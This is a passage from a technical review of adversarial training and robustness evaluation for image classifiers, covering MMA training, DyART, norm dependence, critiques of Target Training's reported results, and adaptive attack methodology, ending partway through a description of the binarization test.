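The comparison gives DDN training an advantage, because Mądry and colleagues trained their network against L∞ changes. But the gain over the undefended network held up under later attacks. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack and tested more than 50 published models with it. The DDN-trained network kept 66.44% accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5, only about a point less than Rony and colleagues reported. Two networks trained against L2 changes with a fixed budget scored 67.68% and 69.24%, so training on the nearest errors was about as good as ordinary adversarial training, but no better.

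### A separate budget for each image

In the one-pixel example, training could change only the boundary. A real network can lower its loss on an attacked picture in other ways. Suppose training can also change the factor of 100, which sets how sharply the probabilities switch at the boundary. If the factor falls to 10 and the boundary moves to 0.48, the loss on the attacked chicken at 0.55 drops from 5.0 to 1.1, but the unaltered chicken's minimal distance also shrinks, from 0.10 to 0.08.

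Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, worked out when this can happen. A training step that lowers the worst logit-gap loss within the budget increases an image's minimal distance if the budget equals that distance. If the budget is smaller, the step raises a lower bound on the distance. If the budget is larger, as in the example, the step raises only an upper bound, so the distance itself may fall.

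Their remedy, Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training, gives each picture a budget equal to its current minimal distance. The objective is

min over θ of Σ max(0, d_max − d*(x)) over correctly classified pictures + β Σ L over misclassified ones

where d_max is the distance beyond which a picture no longer needs attention and β balances the two sums. Ding and colleagues showed that, to increase d*, one can train on the nearest boundary picture with the correct label. In the one-pixel example, that picture is at 0.5, where both classes have a probability of one half, and a single step moves the boundary to 0.55.

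For each correctly classified picture, the procedure is:

1. Run PGD with the budget stored for this picture from the previous round.
2. Search along the straight line from the original through PGD's result for the point where the classification changes.
3. Store the distance to that point as the new budget.
4. If the distance is below d_max, train on the boundary picture with its correct label, along with the original.

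Ding and colleagues train on misclassified images without altering them. They also added unaltered versions of the correctly classified images, because training without these made the loss so flat around each image that PGD had trouble finding the boundary.

They tested CIFAR-10 networks with 320 PGD attacks per image at each L∞ budget, most of them transferred from other networks:

| Training | Unaltered images | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
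| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed budget of 8/255 | 85.14% | 67.73% | 46.47% | 12.33% |
| Fixed budget of 24/255 | 10.90% | 10.60% | 10.34% | 10.00% |
| Budget rising slowly to 24/255 | 58.36% | 49.05% | 41.13% | 23.76% |
| MMA, d_max = 32/255 | 84.36% | 64.82% | 47.18% | 18.91% |

Training with a fixed budget of 24/255 failed completely, but it worked when the budget started at zero and grew over 50 epochs. This fits the theory, because an untrained network's minimal distances are small, so a large budget exceeds nearly all of them. MMA was much less sensitive to its own setting.

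Ding and colleagues also tracked the L2 distances of 500 training images to the decision boundary. Both kinds of training increased the average distance, but 37.8% of the images still had a distance below 0.05 after fixed-budget training, compared with 20.4% after MMA.

MMA's robust accuracy under L∞ was lower than reported. Croce and Hein measured 41.44% at 8/255 instead of the reported 47.18%, and RobustBench also lists 41.44%. Mądry and colleagues' larger network scored 44.04% in the same test. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trained one network design with both methods and got 44.02% for MMA and 53.20% for ordinary adversarial training. Under L2, AutoAttack lowered MMA's reported 66.18% by only 0.09 percentage points.

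The L∞ network seems to have been harder to search with untargeted attacks than with targeted ones. One attack that Croce and Hein tried left it with 50.26% accuracy when untargeted and 41.74% when aimed at each wrong class in turn. The same switch changed the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network by less than two percentage points. MMA finds its boundary pictures with an untargeted search, so it may have pushed the boundary back mainly in the places such a search finds. According to *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024), it may also matter that MMA keeps its training pictures on the boundary and never pushes them further into a wrong class.

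Xu and colleagues proposed a related method, DyART (Dynamics-Aware Robust Training), which gives small distances priority. Its loss adds exp(−αd*)/α for each correctly classified picture closer to the boundary than a threshold, so larger values of α put more weight on the most vulnerable pictures. To train on this, they derived how the distance changes with the parameters:

∇_θ d* = ∇_θ φ(x̂) / ‖∇ₓ φ(x̂)‖

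where x̂ is the nearest boundary picture and φ is the correct class's lead over its strongest rival. The norm in the denominator is the dual of the one that measures the change, for example L1 when the change is in L∞. DyART scored 54.69% under AutoAttack at 8/255, 1.5 points above ordinary adversarial training, with almost the same accuracy on unaltered images. At 16/255 the lead was 4.7 points.

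### Copies with correct labels

Aghabagherloo, Abadi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Data Duplication on Deep Neural Network-Based Image Classifiers*, studied plain duplication, in which every copy keeps its correct label. They copied randomly chosen CIFAR-10 training images and added them to the set:

| Copies added, as a share of the training set | Standard training: accuracy on unaltered images | Adversarial training: accuracy on unaltered images |
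| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70.72% | 41.16% |
| 30% | 74.12% | 27.39% |
| 60% | 75.11% | 20.90% |

Adding 30% copies to standard training raised accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with the 2.4 points that Lindqvist gained with Target Training. Her gain may therefore have little to do with the decoy labels. The extra images also add training steps to each epoch, which could help because a network at 70.72% accuracy probably has not finished learning.

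Adding duplicated images to adversarial training did not improve robust accuracy, and accuracy on unaltered images fell steeply. Aghabagherloo and colleagues attribute the fall to oversensitivity to particular changes in the duplicated images. This result may not generalise, because their network was very weak even without the copies. When trained against L2 changes of up to 0.5, it classified only 41.16% of unaltered images correctly, while the DDN-trained network reached 89.0% with a limit of 1.0.

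### More training images

New images help far more than copies of existing ones. Since 2021, many of the best results have used images from diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into pictures like those in their training data. In a fairly direct comparison by Xu and colleagues, adding generated images to DyART's training raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 54.69% to 63.89%, and accuracy on unaltered images from 85.55% to 93.69%. The gain in robust accuracy was about six times DyART's advantage over ordinary adversarial training.

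*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, includes a model collection that shows the same trend for one large architecture, WideResNet-70-16. Each cell lists robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 first, then accuracy on unaltered images.

| Training images | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 only (2020) | 57.14% / 85.29% | 74.50% / 90.90% |
| With additional photographs (2020) | 65.87% / 91.10% | 80.53% / 94.74% |
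| With images from a diffusion model (2021) | 64.20% / 88.54% | 80.42% / 92.41% |
| With images from a better diffusion model (2023) | 70.69% / 93.25% | 84.97% / 95.54% |

The training recipes also changed between these entries, so the images do not explain the whole difference, but generated images had overtaken additional photographs by 2023. One likely reason more data helps is that adversarially trained models tend to memorise the hardest training images, which is more difficult when there are many more of them.

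The 84.97% in the last row is the highest L2 score listed. An even larger network, WideResNet-94-16 from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), has the highest L∞ score, 73.71%.

### Computation and accuracy on unaltered images

Each step of a gradient attack takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step. An epoch therefore takes roughly 11 times as much computation with ten-step PGD, and about 100 times as much with 100-step DDN, as an ordinary epoch. By this count, the 30 epochs of DDN training take about 15 times as much computation as the 200 ordinary epochs before them. Target Training only doubles the computation per epoch.

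Searching for the nearest boundary also adds computation. Brooks and colleagues note that FAB has to approximate the boundary with every other class at each step, which becomes impractical for datasets with many classes. DyART avoids this by combining the other classes into one smooth score, so the computation per step no longer depends on the number of classes. It still takes 20 steps to find each image on the boundary.

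The loss of accuracy on unaltered images has become much smaller. RobustBench lists an undefended network with 94.78% accuracy, 1.1 points above the L∞ leader and 0.8 points below the L2 leader. But both leaders are much larger than that network and were trained on generated images, and an undefended network with the same advantages would probably do better. Much of the accuracy loss has thus been traded for more computation. Without extra data, the L∞ version of WideResNet-70-16 is still more than nine points below the undefended network.

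### Does adversarial training steer attacks?

Lindqvist suggested that adversarial training works because attacks converge on the attacked images used in training, which the network classifies correctly. If so, the training could work without moving the boundary.

An adversarially trained network labels a perturbed image of a chicken "chicken", so the attack has not yet succeeded and has to continue. The network has no decoy outputs at which the attack could stop. Steering the attack could protect the network only if the search got stuck, which would be a form of gradient masking.

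If a defence steers the search so that it gets stuck, attacks should fail often, and those that succeed need not make larger changes. If the boundary has moved, attacks should keep succeeding but with larger changes. In Rony and colleagues' tests, Carlini-Wagner succeeded on every image for all three CIFAR-10 networks. The median distance, taken over the three attacks, was almost five times as large for Mądry and colleagues' network as for the undefended one, and almost seven times as large for the DDN-trained network.

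Those distances are upper limits on the distance to the nearest error, so the attacks might have missed closer ones. But the DDN-trained network's robust accuracy was between 66.4% and 66.8% under each of three differently built gradient attacks in AutoAttack, and it is unlikely that all three failed on the same share of images. On Mądry and colleagues' network, an attack without gradients left 53.10% accuracy, more than the gradient attacks did. If misleading gradients were protecting the network, one would expect the attack without gradients to leave lower accuracy than the others.

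Xu and colleagues ran one step of adversarial training on partly trained networks and calculated whether the boundary moved towards or away from each picture. Among vulnerable pictures, those with a minimal distance below 8/255, the boundary moved away from most but closer to about 29%. On the network that had started with ordinary training, DyART reduced that share from 29.2% to 15.3%.

Lindqvist's comparison of copies with attacked images cannot settle the question, because her minimum-perturbation attacks did not limit the size of the change. The copies also needed decoy labels to work, while adversarial training does not.

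A weaker version of her suggestion, that a network can learn to resist the search used in training better than it resists others, is more plausible. The network of Kurakin and colleagues, which withstood single-step attacks but not repeated small steps, is an extreme case, and MMA's L∞ network may be a milder one. AutoAttack lowered the reported robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network by only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%, while the undefended network on RobustBench scores zero.

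## How the result depends on the distance measure

Adversarial training can move a classifier's boundaries away from the images it classifies, but the size of the gain depends on the distance measure. A network may withstand small changes spread over a whole image and still fail when a few pixels change a lot. Results vary even more for Target Training, whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2021 was about 85% under the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack and 7% under an L∞ attack. That difference probably comes less from the norm than from the outputs each attack worked on.

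### One boundary, several distances

For a linear classifier with score s(x) = w·x + b, the minimal distance has an exact formula under every Lp norm from L1 to L∞:

d*(x) = |s(x)| / ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Here ‖w‖_q is the dual norm, the counterpart of the norm that measures the change. L2 is its own dual, and L1 and L∞ are each other's. The formula follows from Hölder's inequality, by which a change δ can alter the score by at most ‖δ‖ₚ · ‖w‖_q. In the two-pixel example with weights (3, 4) and a score of 1, it gives three distances to the same boundary:

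| Distance | Dual norm of the weights | Minimal distance | Change to the two pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | 4 (the larger weight) | 0.25 | (0, −0.25) |
| L2 | 5 | 0.2 | (−0.12, −0.16) |
| L∞ | 7 (the sum of the weights) | 0.143 | (−0.143, −0.143) |

Under L1, a given amount of change adds the same distance in either pixel, so the attacker changes only the pixel with the larger weight. Under L∞, only the largest change counts, so the attacker moves both pixels by the full amount. This is why FGSM (the fast gradient sign method), Goodfellow and colleagues' single-step attack, uses the sign of each slope and ignores its size. L0 has no dual norm. In this example, changing one pixel is enough, provided it has room to change by 0.25.

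A second classifier with weights (5, 0) and the same score also has an L2 distance of 0.2, but its L∞ distance is larger than the first classifier's (0.2 against 0.143) and its L1 distance is smaller (0.2 against 0.25). Concentrating the weights on one pixel makes the classifier more robust to L∞ changes but less robust to L1 changes. Training against one norm can therefore reduce robustness under another.

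The formula is only approximate for a neural network, but attacks still use it. Scionis and colleagues adapted the PGD attack from AutoAttack to search for minimal distances, and their version uses the dual norm of the gradient to choose its first budget.

Sizes under different norms are hard to compare on real images. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 size of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. For the three customary CIFAR-10 limits, the largest possible sizes are:

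| Limit | Largest L1 size | Largest L2 size | Largest L∞ size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 of 12 | 12 | 3.46 | 1 |
| L2 of 0.5 | 27.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L∞ of 8/255 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |

Each limit allows changes that the other two forbid. A network that withstands every change within one of them may still fail within another.

### Target Training against L∞ attacks

In 2020 Lindqvist claimed that Target Training "has no norm limitation". The choice of norm should indeed rarely matter if an attack accepts the decoy as a wrong answer, because a copy lies at distance zero from its original under every norm. For the CIFAR-10 ship discussed earlier, the gap to the nearest other class was about 28 times the gap to the ship's own decoy. Assuming both gaps close equally fast under L2, switching to L∞ could make the other class nearer than the decoy only if the decoy gap's slopes were concentrated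 in very few pixel values and the other gap's slopes were spread over nearly the whole image.

The 2020 results supported the claim. Under the Carlini-Wagner L∞ attack, the defended network kept 84.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 42.0% for the undefended one. On MNIST the figures were 96.3% and 82.1%. For PGD and FGSM, which do not minimise distance, Lindqvist trained on attacked images with decoy labels and reported CIFAR-10 accuracy of 76.3% under PGD and 72.1% under FGSM.

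A year later, the defended network was 21.3% accurate under the Carlini-Wagner L∞ attack, slightly below the undefended network's 23.6%. Under PGD, accuracy was 7.1% with the defence and 10.9% without it. Lindqvist then limited her conclusion to attacks other than L∞. She attributed the PGD result to the small size of her networks and expected larger ones to do better.

Lindqvist also used different software for the L2 and L∞ attacks in 2021. She ran Carlini-Wagner L2 and DeepFool with CleverHans, a public library of attacks, and all the L∞ attacks with ART, IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. She doesn't report results for any attack in both libraries, so the libraries could equally explain a difference between the L2 and L∞ results.

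The merging step had changed too: in 2020 it was a separate calculation, in 2021 the network's final layer. For her "adaptive" test, Lindqvist removed that layer while generating the attacked images. The CIFAR-10 results for all three arrangements are:

| Attack | Library in 2021 | 2021, merging layer present | 2021, merging layer removed | 2020, no merging layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
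| Carlini-Wagner L2, κ = 0 | CleverHans | 84.8% | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| DeepFool (L2) | CleverHans | 86.6% | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2, κ = 40 | CleverHans | 76.4% | 76.4% | 77.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner L∞ | ART | 21.3% | 84.2% | 84.2% |
| PGD (L∞) | ART | 7.1% | 76.3% | 76.3% |
| FGSM (L∞) | ART | 72.0% | 72.1% | 72.1% |

Removing the merging layer raised accuracy by 63 percentage points under the Carlini-Wagner L∞ attack and by 69 under PGD, while the L2 figures barely changed. Without the layer, all three L∞ figures match the 2020 figures to the decimal.

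The norm alone cannot explain this pattern, because the same L∞ attack was either highly effective or nearly harmless depending on one layer. Network size cannot explain it either, because both tests used the same trainable layers.

A likelier explanation is that the attacks worked on different outputs, though this is only an inference from the figures. If the ART attacks used the complete network's ten merged probabilities, they had to change the merged answer to succeed, which they mostly did. The CleverHans attacks may have used the 20 outputs throughout and repeatedly stopped at the decoys.

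This is consistent with how CleverHans handles models. Lindqvist wrote her networks in Keras, and CleverHans's wrapper for Keras models looks for a layer with a softmax activation and stops with an error if there is none. In *AttributeError*, au.tumn posted an error trace in which FGSM takes its labels from the wrapper's probability function, which looks up the softmax layer. In Lindqvist's 2021 network, the softmax layer is the one with 20 outputs and comes before the merging layer, so an attack through this wrapper would bypass the merging layer. However, the trace does not show which release of CleverHans was used, and Lindqvist does not say in her papers whether she used the wrapper.

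FGSM also ran in ART, but the merging layer made almost no difference to its result. The network in this test had been trained on FGSM images with a limit of 0.3, nearly ten times 8/255, and may have learned to recognise them. In 2020, a network trained this way kept 72.1% accuracy under FGSM at 0.3 but only 40.8% at 0.01, although the changes were thirty times smaller. An adversarially trained network had similar accuracies of 71.8% and 42.1%. A network that recognises the traces of one attack may do so whichever outputs the attack used.

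Part of the PGD gap may also come from training, because Lindqvist's procedure generates the attacked training images on the network without its merging layer. Testing without the layer therefore repeats the attack used in training, while testing with it uses a version of PGD that was not part of training. This cannot explain the gap under Carlini-Wagner L∞, because that network was trained only on plain copies.

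Running the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack on the ten merged probabilities would distinguish between the two explanations. If the inference is right, accuracy should fall about as far as it did under L∞.

### How reliable the L∞ figures are

The undefended scores show that Lindqvist's L∞ tests changed between the two papers. Under PGD, the undefended CIFAR-10 network scored 32.7% in 2020 and 10.9% in 2021. Under FGSM, the undefended MNIST network scored 10.0% in 2020, when Lindqvist used CleverHans, and 90.7% in 2021, when she used ART with the same limit. The MNIST difference is far too large to be ordinary variation between training runs.

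The 2021 attacks on MNIST were generally weak. Carlini-Wagner L∞ left the undefended network with 94.2% accuracy, so the defended network's 96.1% is no evidence of robustness. Under PGD, however, the defended network kept 57.9% accuracy with the merging layer and 92.3% without it, the same pattern as on CIFAR-10.

Adversarial training appears to do far better than Target Training against PGD on CIFAR-10, with 76.2% accuracy in 2021, but this figure is also doubtful. It exceeds the RobustBench record of 73.71%, although Lindqvist's network is small, and is only 0.7 points below the same network's accuracy on unaltered images. PGD images made on the undefended network cut the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 10.0% and Target Training's to 10.8%. A direct attack should do at least as much damage as transferred images, so the direct attack on the adversarially trained network very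 probably failed.

The size of the PGD changes is also uncertain. Lindqvist gives the CIFAR-10 limit as 8 for PGD and 0.3 for FGSM. The limit of 0.3 makes sense only if pixels run from 0 to 1, and on that scale the 8 presumably means 8/255. If the software used 8 itself as the limit, PGD could change any pixel to any value, and accuracies near 10%, the level of random guessing, would be unsurprising.

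Target Training gave no advantage under two of Lindqvist's three targeted L∞ attacks, which could not stop at an image's own decoy. Its accuracy was 69.0% under Carlini-Wagner L∞ and 21.4% under PGD, compared with 72.7% and 44.9% for the undefended network. FGSM was again the exception, with Target Training at 77.9% and the undefended network at 46.4%.

The 2020 paper also shows how networks trained on one attack's images, under decoy labels, fared against other attacks on CIFAR-10:

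| Images used in training | Carlini-Wagner L2, κ = 40 | DeepFool (L2) | PGD (L∞) | FGSM at 0.3 (L∞) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlini-Wagner L2, κ = 40 | 77.7% | 75.8% | 10.0% | 10.6% |
| PGD | 7.3% | 15.0% | 76.3% | 10.7% |
| FGSM at 0.3 | 49.9% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 72.1% |
| Undefended network | 8.5% | 9.2% | 32.7% | 11.8% |

Training on either PGD or FGSM gave almost no protection against the other, even though both are L∞ attacks. What the networks learned was mostly specific to an attack, so the apparent protection against L2 but not L∞ in the first row may not be due to the distance measure.

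### Adversarial training under other norms

The dependence on the norm is much easier to establish for adversarial training. Scionis and colleagues attacked each of 20 CIFAR-10 defences under four norms, regardless of which norm it was trained against. The table gives the robust accuracy of six of these networks on 1,000 test images at the customary perturbation limits.

| Trained against | L0 score | L1 of 12 | L2 of 0.5 | L∞ of 8/255 |
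| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | 72.2 | 0.3% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| L1 | 63.4 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| L2 (ResNet-18) | 50.1 | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| L∞ (ResNet-18) | 23.5 | 4.4% | 65.3% | 57.4% |
| L∞ (first in the L∞ ranking) | 36.0 | 7.8% | 62.7% | 66.7% |
| L1, L2 and L∞ together | 64.6 | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% |

The L0 score summarises robustness over all perturbation budgets. It compares the area under a network's robust-accuracy curve with the area for a hypothetical network that has the largest minimal distance found for any tested defence on every image. A score of 100 would mean that no other defence did better on any image.

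The two ResNet-18 networks come from the same research group. The one trained against L2 is 13 points less robust under L∞ than the one trained against L∞, but 12 points more robust under L2 and 39 points more robust under L1. The dual norms suggest that this is because training against L∞ rewards a small total of all the slopes but still permits a few steep ones, where an L1 attack can concentrate its change.

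Faulty attacks are a much less likely explanation here than for Target Training, because these networks have no decoys and AutoAttack gives similar figures. For the L∞-trained ResNet-18 under L1, AutoAttack left 5.3% instead of 4.4%.

Two networks trained against the same norm can differ greatly in their robustness to attacks under another. All ten ImageNet defences that Scionis and colleagues tested had been trained against L∞. One kept 51.3% accuracy at the usual L∞ limit of 4/255 and 40.7% at an L1 limit of 40. Another kept 39.6% under L∞ but only 3.2% under L1. Scionis and colleagues do not explain the difference.

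### Several norms at once

Real attackers can choose whichever norm suits them. If an attacker may use a change within any of the three limits, a network's robust accuracy cannot exceed its lowest single-norm robust accuracy, and is usually lower because different images fail under different norms.

By this measure, training against several norms does not always give the broadest protection. The network trained against L1, L2 and L∞ together has a ceiling of 36.0%, about the same as the L1-trained network's 35.7%. The L2-trained ResNet-18 has a ceiling of 43.6% and is more robust under each of the three norms separately. The networks also differ in training method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of combining norms.

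Testing only at the usual limits also does not show the multi-norm network's relative strength against larger L2 perturbations. At an L2 size of 0.5, its robust accuracy is 58.9%, 11 points lower than that of one of the strongest L∞-trained networks. It outperforms that network at larger L2 sizes and scores slightly higher over the whole curve (60.4 against 59.5).

Training against L0 changes produced the best L0 score but almost no robustness under the other norms. Robustness from training against L1 changes transferred much better to L0. Changing four pixels of a colour image alters at most 12 values by at most 1 each, so the change always stays within the L1 limit of 12. AutoAttack has no L0 version, and RobustBench's rankings cover only L2 and L∞.

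### Distances closer to human vision

Lp distances can be a poor measure of how visible a change is. Brightening every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 5/255 is hard to see, but gives an L2 size of 1.09, more than twice the customary limit of 0.5. Changing one colour value of a single pixel by 0.5 leaves a visible speck, yet its L2 size is exactly at the limit. Perceptual distances are meant to correct this, for example by comparing the features that a separate network extracts from the two images.

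In principle, a decoy could also divert a search that uses a non-Lp distance, because the original image is still at distance zero from itself. Lindqvist tested Target Training only under Lp distances, and Wang and colleagues did the same with DUCAT. Scionis and colleagues leave for later work both semantic changes, which alter a picture's content, and changes confined to a patch.

### DUCAT under L2

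Wang and colleagues also tested their DUCAT networks, which they had trained against L∞ changes, under L2. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the L2 version of AutoAttack was:

| Training method | Without decoys | With DUCAT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | 58.18% | 66.58% |
| TRADES | 56.43% | 55.44% |
| MART | 57.44% | 68.13% |
| Consistency training | 59.36% | 67.06% |

The L2 limit is not stated alongside these results. It was probably the usual 0.5, because Scionis and colleagues measured 58.6% at that limit on another L∞-trained network, which is close to the 58.18% for PGD training without decoys.

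The average gain of 6.5 points that Wang and colleagues take as evidence that the defence generalises across norms could be illusory. AutoAttack counts the decoy as a wrong answer under L2, just as it does under L∞, where Yu and colleagues showed the gain to be illusory.

Yu and colleagues' L∞ result does not determine robustness at an L2 limit of 0.5, because a successful change within 8/255 can have an L2 size of up to 1.74. The 29.52% accuracy that the PGD version kept under their attack is therefore an upper bound on its accuracy only at that larger L2 limit. At 0.5, its accuracy could be above or below the 58.18% of the network without decoys. The loss in their attack does not depend on the norm, so an L2 test would only require changing how the attack takes its steps and limits the total change to the image.

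## How such defences are tested

A claim of robustness covers every change that the attacker may make, so one altered version of an image that the classifier gets wrong disproves the claim for that image. Failed attacks don't prove the claim, however many there are, because a better attack might succeed. Random trials are even weaker evidence. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million of them have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion tries. Without a mathematical guarantee, an evaluator can only try hard to break the defence and report what happened, and the result is only as reliable as the attacks were strong.

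An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence, using knowledge of how it works, to disprove the claims made for it. Running existing attacks at their default settings, even strong ones, doesn't count, because their designers tuned them on earlier defences. The evaluator has to work out why the defence might stop those attacks and change them accordingly, as Yu and colleagues did when they made their attack avoid both members of a decoy pair. The attack must also stay within the limits of the claim. If a defence is claimed to withstand L2 changes of up to 1.5, an image with a larger change doesn't break it.

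### The review of thirteen defences

Almost no papers on defences used adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020, according to Tramèr and colleagues. To find out whether these tests were good enough, they picked thirteen defences, each illustrating a different idea, from three leading machine-learning conferences. For each defence, they read the paper and the code, wrote down hypotheses about why it might fail, and built an attack based on the most promising ones. They started with plain gradient descent and made the attack more complicated only when that failed.

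All thirteen defences proved much weaker than reported, and most added no robustness. The researchers who developed twelve of them confirmed the results, and the other team did not reply.

One of the thirteen defences keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values are kept, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient at any single point is useless to an attacker. Tramèr and colleagues instead followed the average gradient over 20,000 random points around the image. Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 fell from a reported 13.1% to zero for the version without adversarial training, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the version with it, far below what adversarial training achieves alone. DUCAT later had a milder form of the same problem.

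Another defence tried to detect attacked images by adding random noise and checking whether the logits changed abnormally. This works against standard attacks because minimum-perturbation attacks leave an image so close to a decision boundary that noise pushes it back across, while fixed-budget attacks leave it with unusually high confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its logits matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The detector caught 17% of these images, and none once the attack also averaged over the noise.

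No single attack would have broken all thirteen defences, although every technique used was already well known. Tramèr and colleagues therefore warn against treating their attacks as templates. They add that someone can build a defence that stops any given attack without being robust. The classifier with a duplicated last layer, described earlier, is one such defence. An untargeted attack on its 20 outputs ends without causing a misclassification, even though the boundaries between real classes have not moved.

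In 2021 Lindqvist reviewed the methods that had broken earlier defences and concluded that none could be used on Target Training, because it has no detector, no preprocessing and no special loss. That argument rules out only old attacks. The one new attack she designed removed the merging layer, and removing it made the attacker's task harder.

### Warning signs in Target Training's results

Published results can show that an attack failed even when nobody has found a better one. Several results for Target Training do this, some more conclusively than others.

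An accuracy of about 85% under Carlini-Wagner L2 and DeepFool is the clearest sign that an attack has failed. These attacks set no limit on the size of the change, so an error must exist for every image, since an attacker could swap in a picture of another class. The attack missed that error on every image the classifier still got right. The accuracy does not show how large a change was needed to cause an error, and a robust classifier would produce the same figures if the attack were weak enough.

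**More iterations.** In 2020 Lindqvist ran the Carlini-Wagner attack for longer and got these accuracies:

| Iterations | CIFAR-10: Target Training | CIFAR-10: undefended | MNIST: Target Training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 85.6% | 8.8% | 96.3% |
| 10,000 | 86.1% | 8.7% | 96.6% |
| 100,000 | 86.2% | 8.9% | 96.6% |

The rise on CIFAR-10 is about 60 of the 10,000 test images, while the undefended network's accuracy changed by at most 20 images. As explained earlier, the longer search was probably settling on decoys. That is a reason to change the attack's goal, but these figures aren't enough to estimate how many errors the changed attack would find. In 2021, a tenfold increase in iterations raised accuracy by only 0.12 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.04 on MNIST, which is too little to mean much without the earlier result.

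The targeted Carlini-Wagner L2 attack left even the undefended CIFAR-10 network with 84.0% accuracy, although it had succeeded every time in Carlini and Wagner's experiments. Lindqvist's explanation is that targeted attacks are much weaker than untargeted ones. That can be true when the size of the perturbation is capped, because a randomly chosen class is usually further away than the nearest one. It may explain part of the gap under PGD, which left the same network with 44.9% accuracy when targeted and 10.9% when untargeted. But the Carlini-Wagner attack has no such cap, so a more distant target should only make the perturbation larger.

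At κ = 40, the targeted attack raised the undefended network's accuracy to 85.7%, so the network classified about 140 more images correctly than it did without the attack. Something was almost certainly wrong with the run, but the figures aren't enough to identify the fault. Nobody has tested Target Training against a working targeted attack, so these results don't show that it would fail against one.

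The table gives Target Training's accuracy in both years on adversarial CIFAR-10 images transferred from the undefended network and, for comparison, its accuracy on the 2021 "adaptive" test.

| Attack | 2020: images from the undefended network | 2021: images from the undefended network | 2021: images from the defended network without its merging layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlini-Wagner L2, κ = 0 | 69.9% | 84.7% | 84.7% |
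| Carlini-Wagner L∞ | 76.6% | 84.2% | 84.2% |
| DeepFool | 74.8% | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2, κ = 40 | 34.7% | 35.8% | 76.4% |

The two columns for 2021 are identical in the first three rows. Images made on two different networks are unlikely to produce the same accuracy three times in a row, and the MNIST figures for these attacks also agree to within 0.1 points. The 2021 transfer results for these attacks may come from images made on the defended network, so the 2020 results are safer to use.

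Transfer attacks, which test a defended network on images made to fool another network, prove little about a defence, because many images that barely cross one network's decision boundary would fail against any other network, defended or not. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less.

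A successful attack is more informative here than a failed one. At κ = 40, transferred images reduced accuracy to 35.8%, while the direct attack left it at 76.4%. An attacker with full access to the defended network could also have used the transferred images, so the direct attack missed many errors. Since κ = 40 does not limit how much an image can change, the misclassified images may have been far from the originals.

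Lindqvist took it as a good sign that attacks with many steps did more damage than attacks with one. In her 2021 tests on CIFAR-10, the multi-step attack PGD left 7.1% accuracy and the single-step attack FGSM left 72.0%. She drew the same conclusion in 2020, although PGD had left more accuracy (76.3%) than FGSM (72.1%). Neither comparison is sound, because FGSM could change each pixel by up to 0.3, almost ten times the usual limit, and she tested each attack on a network trained on images from that same attack. PGD also took only seven steps on CIFAR-10 and always started from the original image, whereas evaluators normally try several random starting points.

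### Measuring the distance to a wrong answer

A better test of Target Training would run a minimum-perturbation attack on each image until the merged answer changes, record the size of the perturbation, and repeat this on an undefended network of the same design. Sorting the sizes gives the curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size.

A curve of accuracy against perturbation size must start at the accuracy on unaltered images and never rise. For a balanced ten-class dataset, it must also fall to 10% or less by the distance at which an attacker can turn every image the same plain grey. With pixel values from 0 to 1, this distance is 0.5 under L∞. Under L2, it is at most 0.5 × √3072, or about 27.7, for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 × √784 = 14 for MNIST. If accuracy is still above 10% at that distance, the attack failed. A curve that meets all these conditions may still overstate accuracy under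 attack at the small distances that matter.

The median minimal distance summarises the curve in one number, the distance within which half of the test images have an error. It is less affected than the average by failed searches, which give no distance. If the attack finds distances of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 on four images and fails on a fifth, the median is at most 0.3 whatever the fifth distance is, but the average can't be bounded from these results. If the search fails on more than half of the images, the median can't be bounded either. This would have happened in Lindqvist's tests under Carlini-Wagner L2 and DeepFool, where the final answer stayed correct on about 85% of the CIFAR-10 images.

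Finding errors further away on a defended network than on an undefended one is not enough to show that the defence works. Suppose the attack comes close to the true minimal distances on the undefended network. If it finds errors just as near on the defended one, the defence has not moved the decision boundary further away. If it finds them only at greater distances, the boundary may have moved, or the attack may work less well on the defended network. The evaluator needs a separate check on the attack to distinguish these explanations.

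### The binarization test

One such check is to give the attack a problem with a known answer. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed the binarization test, which builds a network that resembles the defended one but certainly has an adversarial example within the limit. For each test image, the evaluator takes these steps:

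1. Keep the defended network's layers, except the last.
2. Make random altered versions of the image, some well inside the distance limit ε and some exactly at it.
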